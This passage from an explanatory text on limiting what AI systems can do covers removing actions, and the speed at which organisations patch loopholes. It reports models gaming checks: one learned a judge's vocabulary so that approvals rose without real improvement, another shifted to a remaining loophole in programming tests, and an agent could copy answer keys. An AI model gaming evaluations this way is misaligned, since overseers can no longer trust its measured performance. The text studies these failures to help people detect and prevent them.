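When designers can't prove a guarantee that covers every policy, they can reduce the number of policies available to the system. If the parcel company takes breaks out of the planning program's control, the program can no longer produce plans that skip them, so nobody has to measure skipped breaks. Wahi gives the example of an AI agent under evaluation that can't copy the answers because it can't open the file containing them. Such restrictions work the same way whether developers improve the system by training it, selecting among its outputs or rewriting its instructions.

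In Osei's room, removing the rugs is enough to guarantee that deliveries are at least the gain in sensor score minus 1. Without rugs, deliveries can fall short of that gain only by the dirt the robot is holding when time runs out, and it can hold only one piece. The designer doesn't need to record any of the robot's actions.

It is hard to know what to remove. Taking away the rugs still leaves the cupboard. In a real system, actions that the job requires may also combine to cause harm. A planning program has to be able to set delivery times, and tight delivery times are enough to make drivers skip their breaks. Removing an action can also block good policies. For example, a program that can't assign work in the depot will never find Route D.

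People also tend to restore permissions that were once removed. Wahi warns against treating a change that gives an agent access to files as a small edit to its instructions if the change mainly exposes an answer key. The people who approve such a change may not know that another limit depended on the old restriction.

Limiting a system's skill gives weaker assurance than limiting its actions, because an unskilled search may still find a loophole by chance, as digital organisms did when they evolved to play dead. Removing an action prevents the system from taking it by luck or by skill. Limiting skill can still help on average, and Marklund and colleagues' Goldilocks' Law shows that even a poor proxy can be useful to a sufficiently restrained agent.

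### Revising the limit

Most organisations treat a limit as provisional and change it when somebody finds a way round it. Whether this is good enough depends partly on speed. If the planning program finds a new harmful route every 30 days, and the company takes 10 days to notice and block each one, a harmful route is in use about a third of the time. If a better program finds one every five days, two will be open on average, and the company will never have them all blocked. It would have to notice and block routes six times as fast to get back to a third of the time.

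Noticing the problem is usually the slow part, because a satisfied limit raises no alarm. In a production system that Wahi describes, a judging model approved 23.1% of another model's explanations before an automatic change to that model's instructions, and 80.0% after it. The change had only taught the model to use the judge's preferred vocabulary. Precision at finding defects, the real task, hadn't improved, and this was visible only because somebody was also measuring it.

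Wahi's system also includes planted cases whose official answer is deliberately wrong, so honest reasoning should not lead to it. A model that gives the official answer may have seen the answer key. Planted cases can help people discover an exploit sooner, but a match may also be a coincidence, and a model that uses the exploit selectively may not use it on those cases.

Each revision can also leave the underlying weakness in place. When Beigi and colleagues closed two of three loopholes in a set of programming tests, the model moved to the third. Similarly, two stricter rules for anonymizing tables followed k-anonymity. *ℓ-diversity* requires a variety of sensitive values within each group, and *t-closeness* requires the values in each group to resemble those of the whole table. Ganta and colleagues found that comparing two tables still revealed a good deal under both rules. The stricter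 rules also made tables less useful for research, because they required larger groups. In one data set, the average group had about 45 people under k-anonymity, roughly 450 with ℓ-diversity added and close to 1,300 with t-closeness.

Dwork describes a similar cycle in cryptography, in which people proposed a scheme, broke it and proposed another, until better definitions of security let the field make progress. Differential privacy was an attempt to do the same for data. Revision can therefore end well if people learn from the failures what the limit should have required of every policy. It can also end because no ways around the limit remain, though a designer can be confident of that only in a world as small as Osei's.

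It would help to know whether safeguards are improving as fast as AI systems. But *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* points out that control may still be adequate when capability is pulling ahead of it, because the safeguards may have had plenty of margin. A steady gap isn't reassuring either if the arrangement was unsafe from the start. The kind of harm matters at least as much as whether safeguards keep pace. Ten days of skipped rest breaks will cause some accidents, but the company can then restore the breaks. A hospital can't take back a table it has published, so revising the rule protects only the people in later tables.
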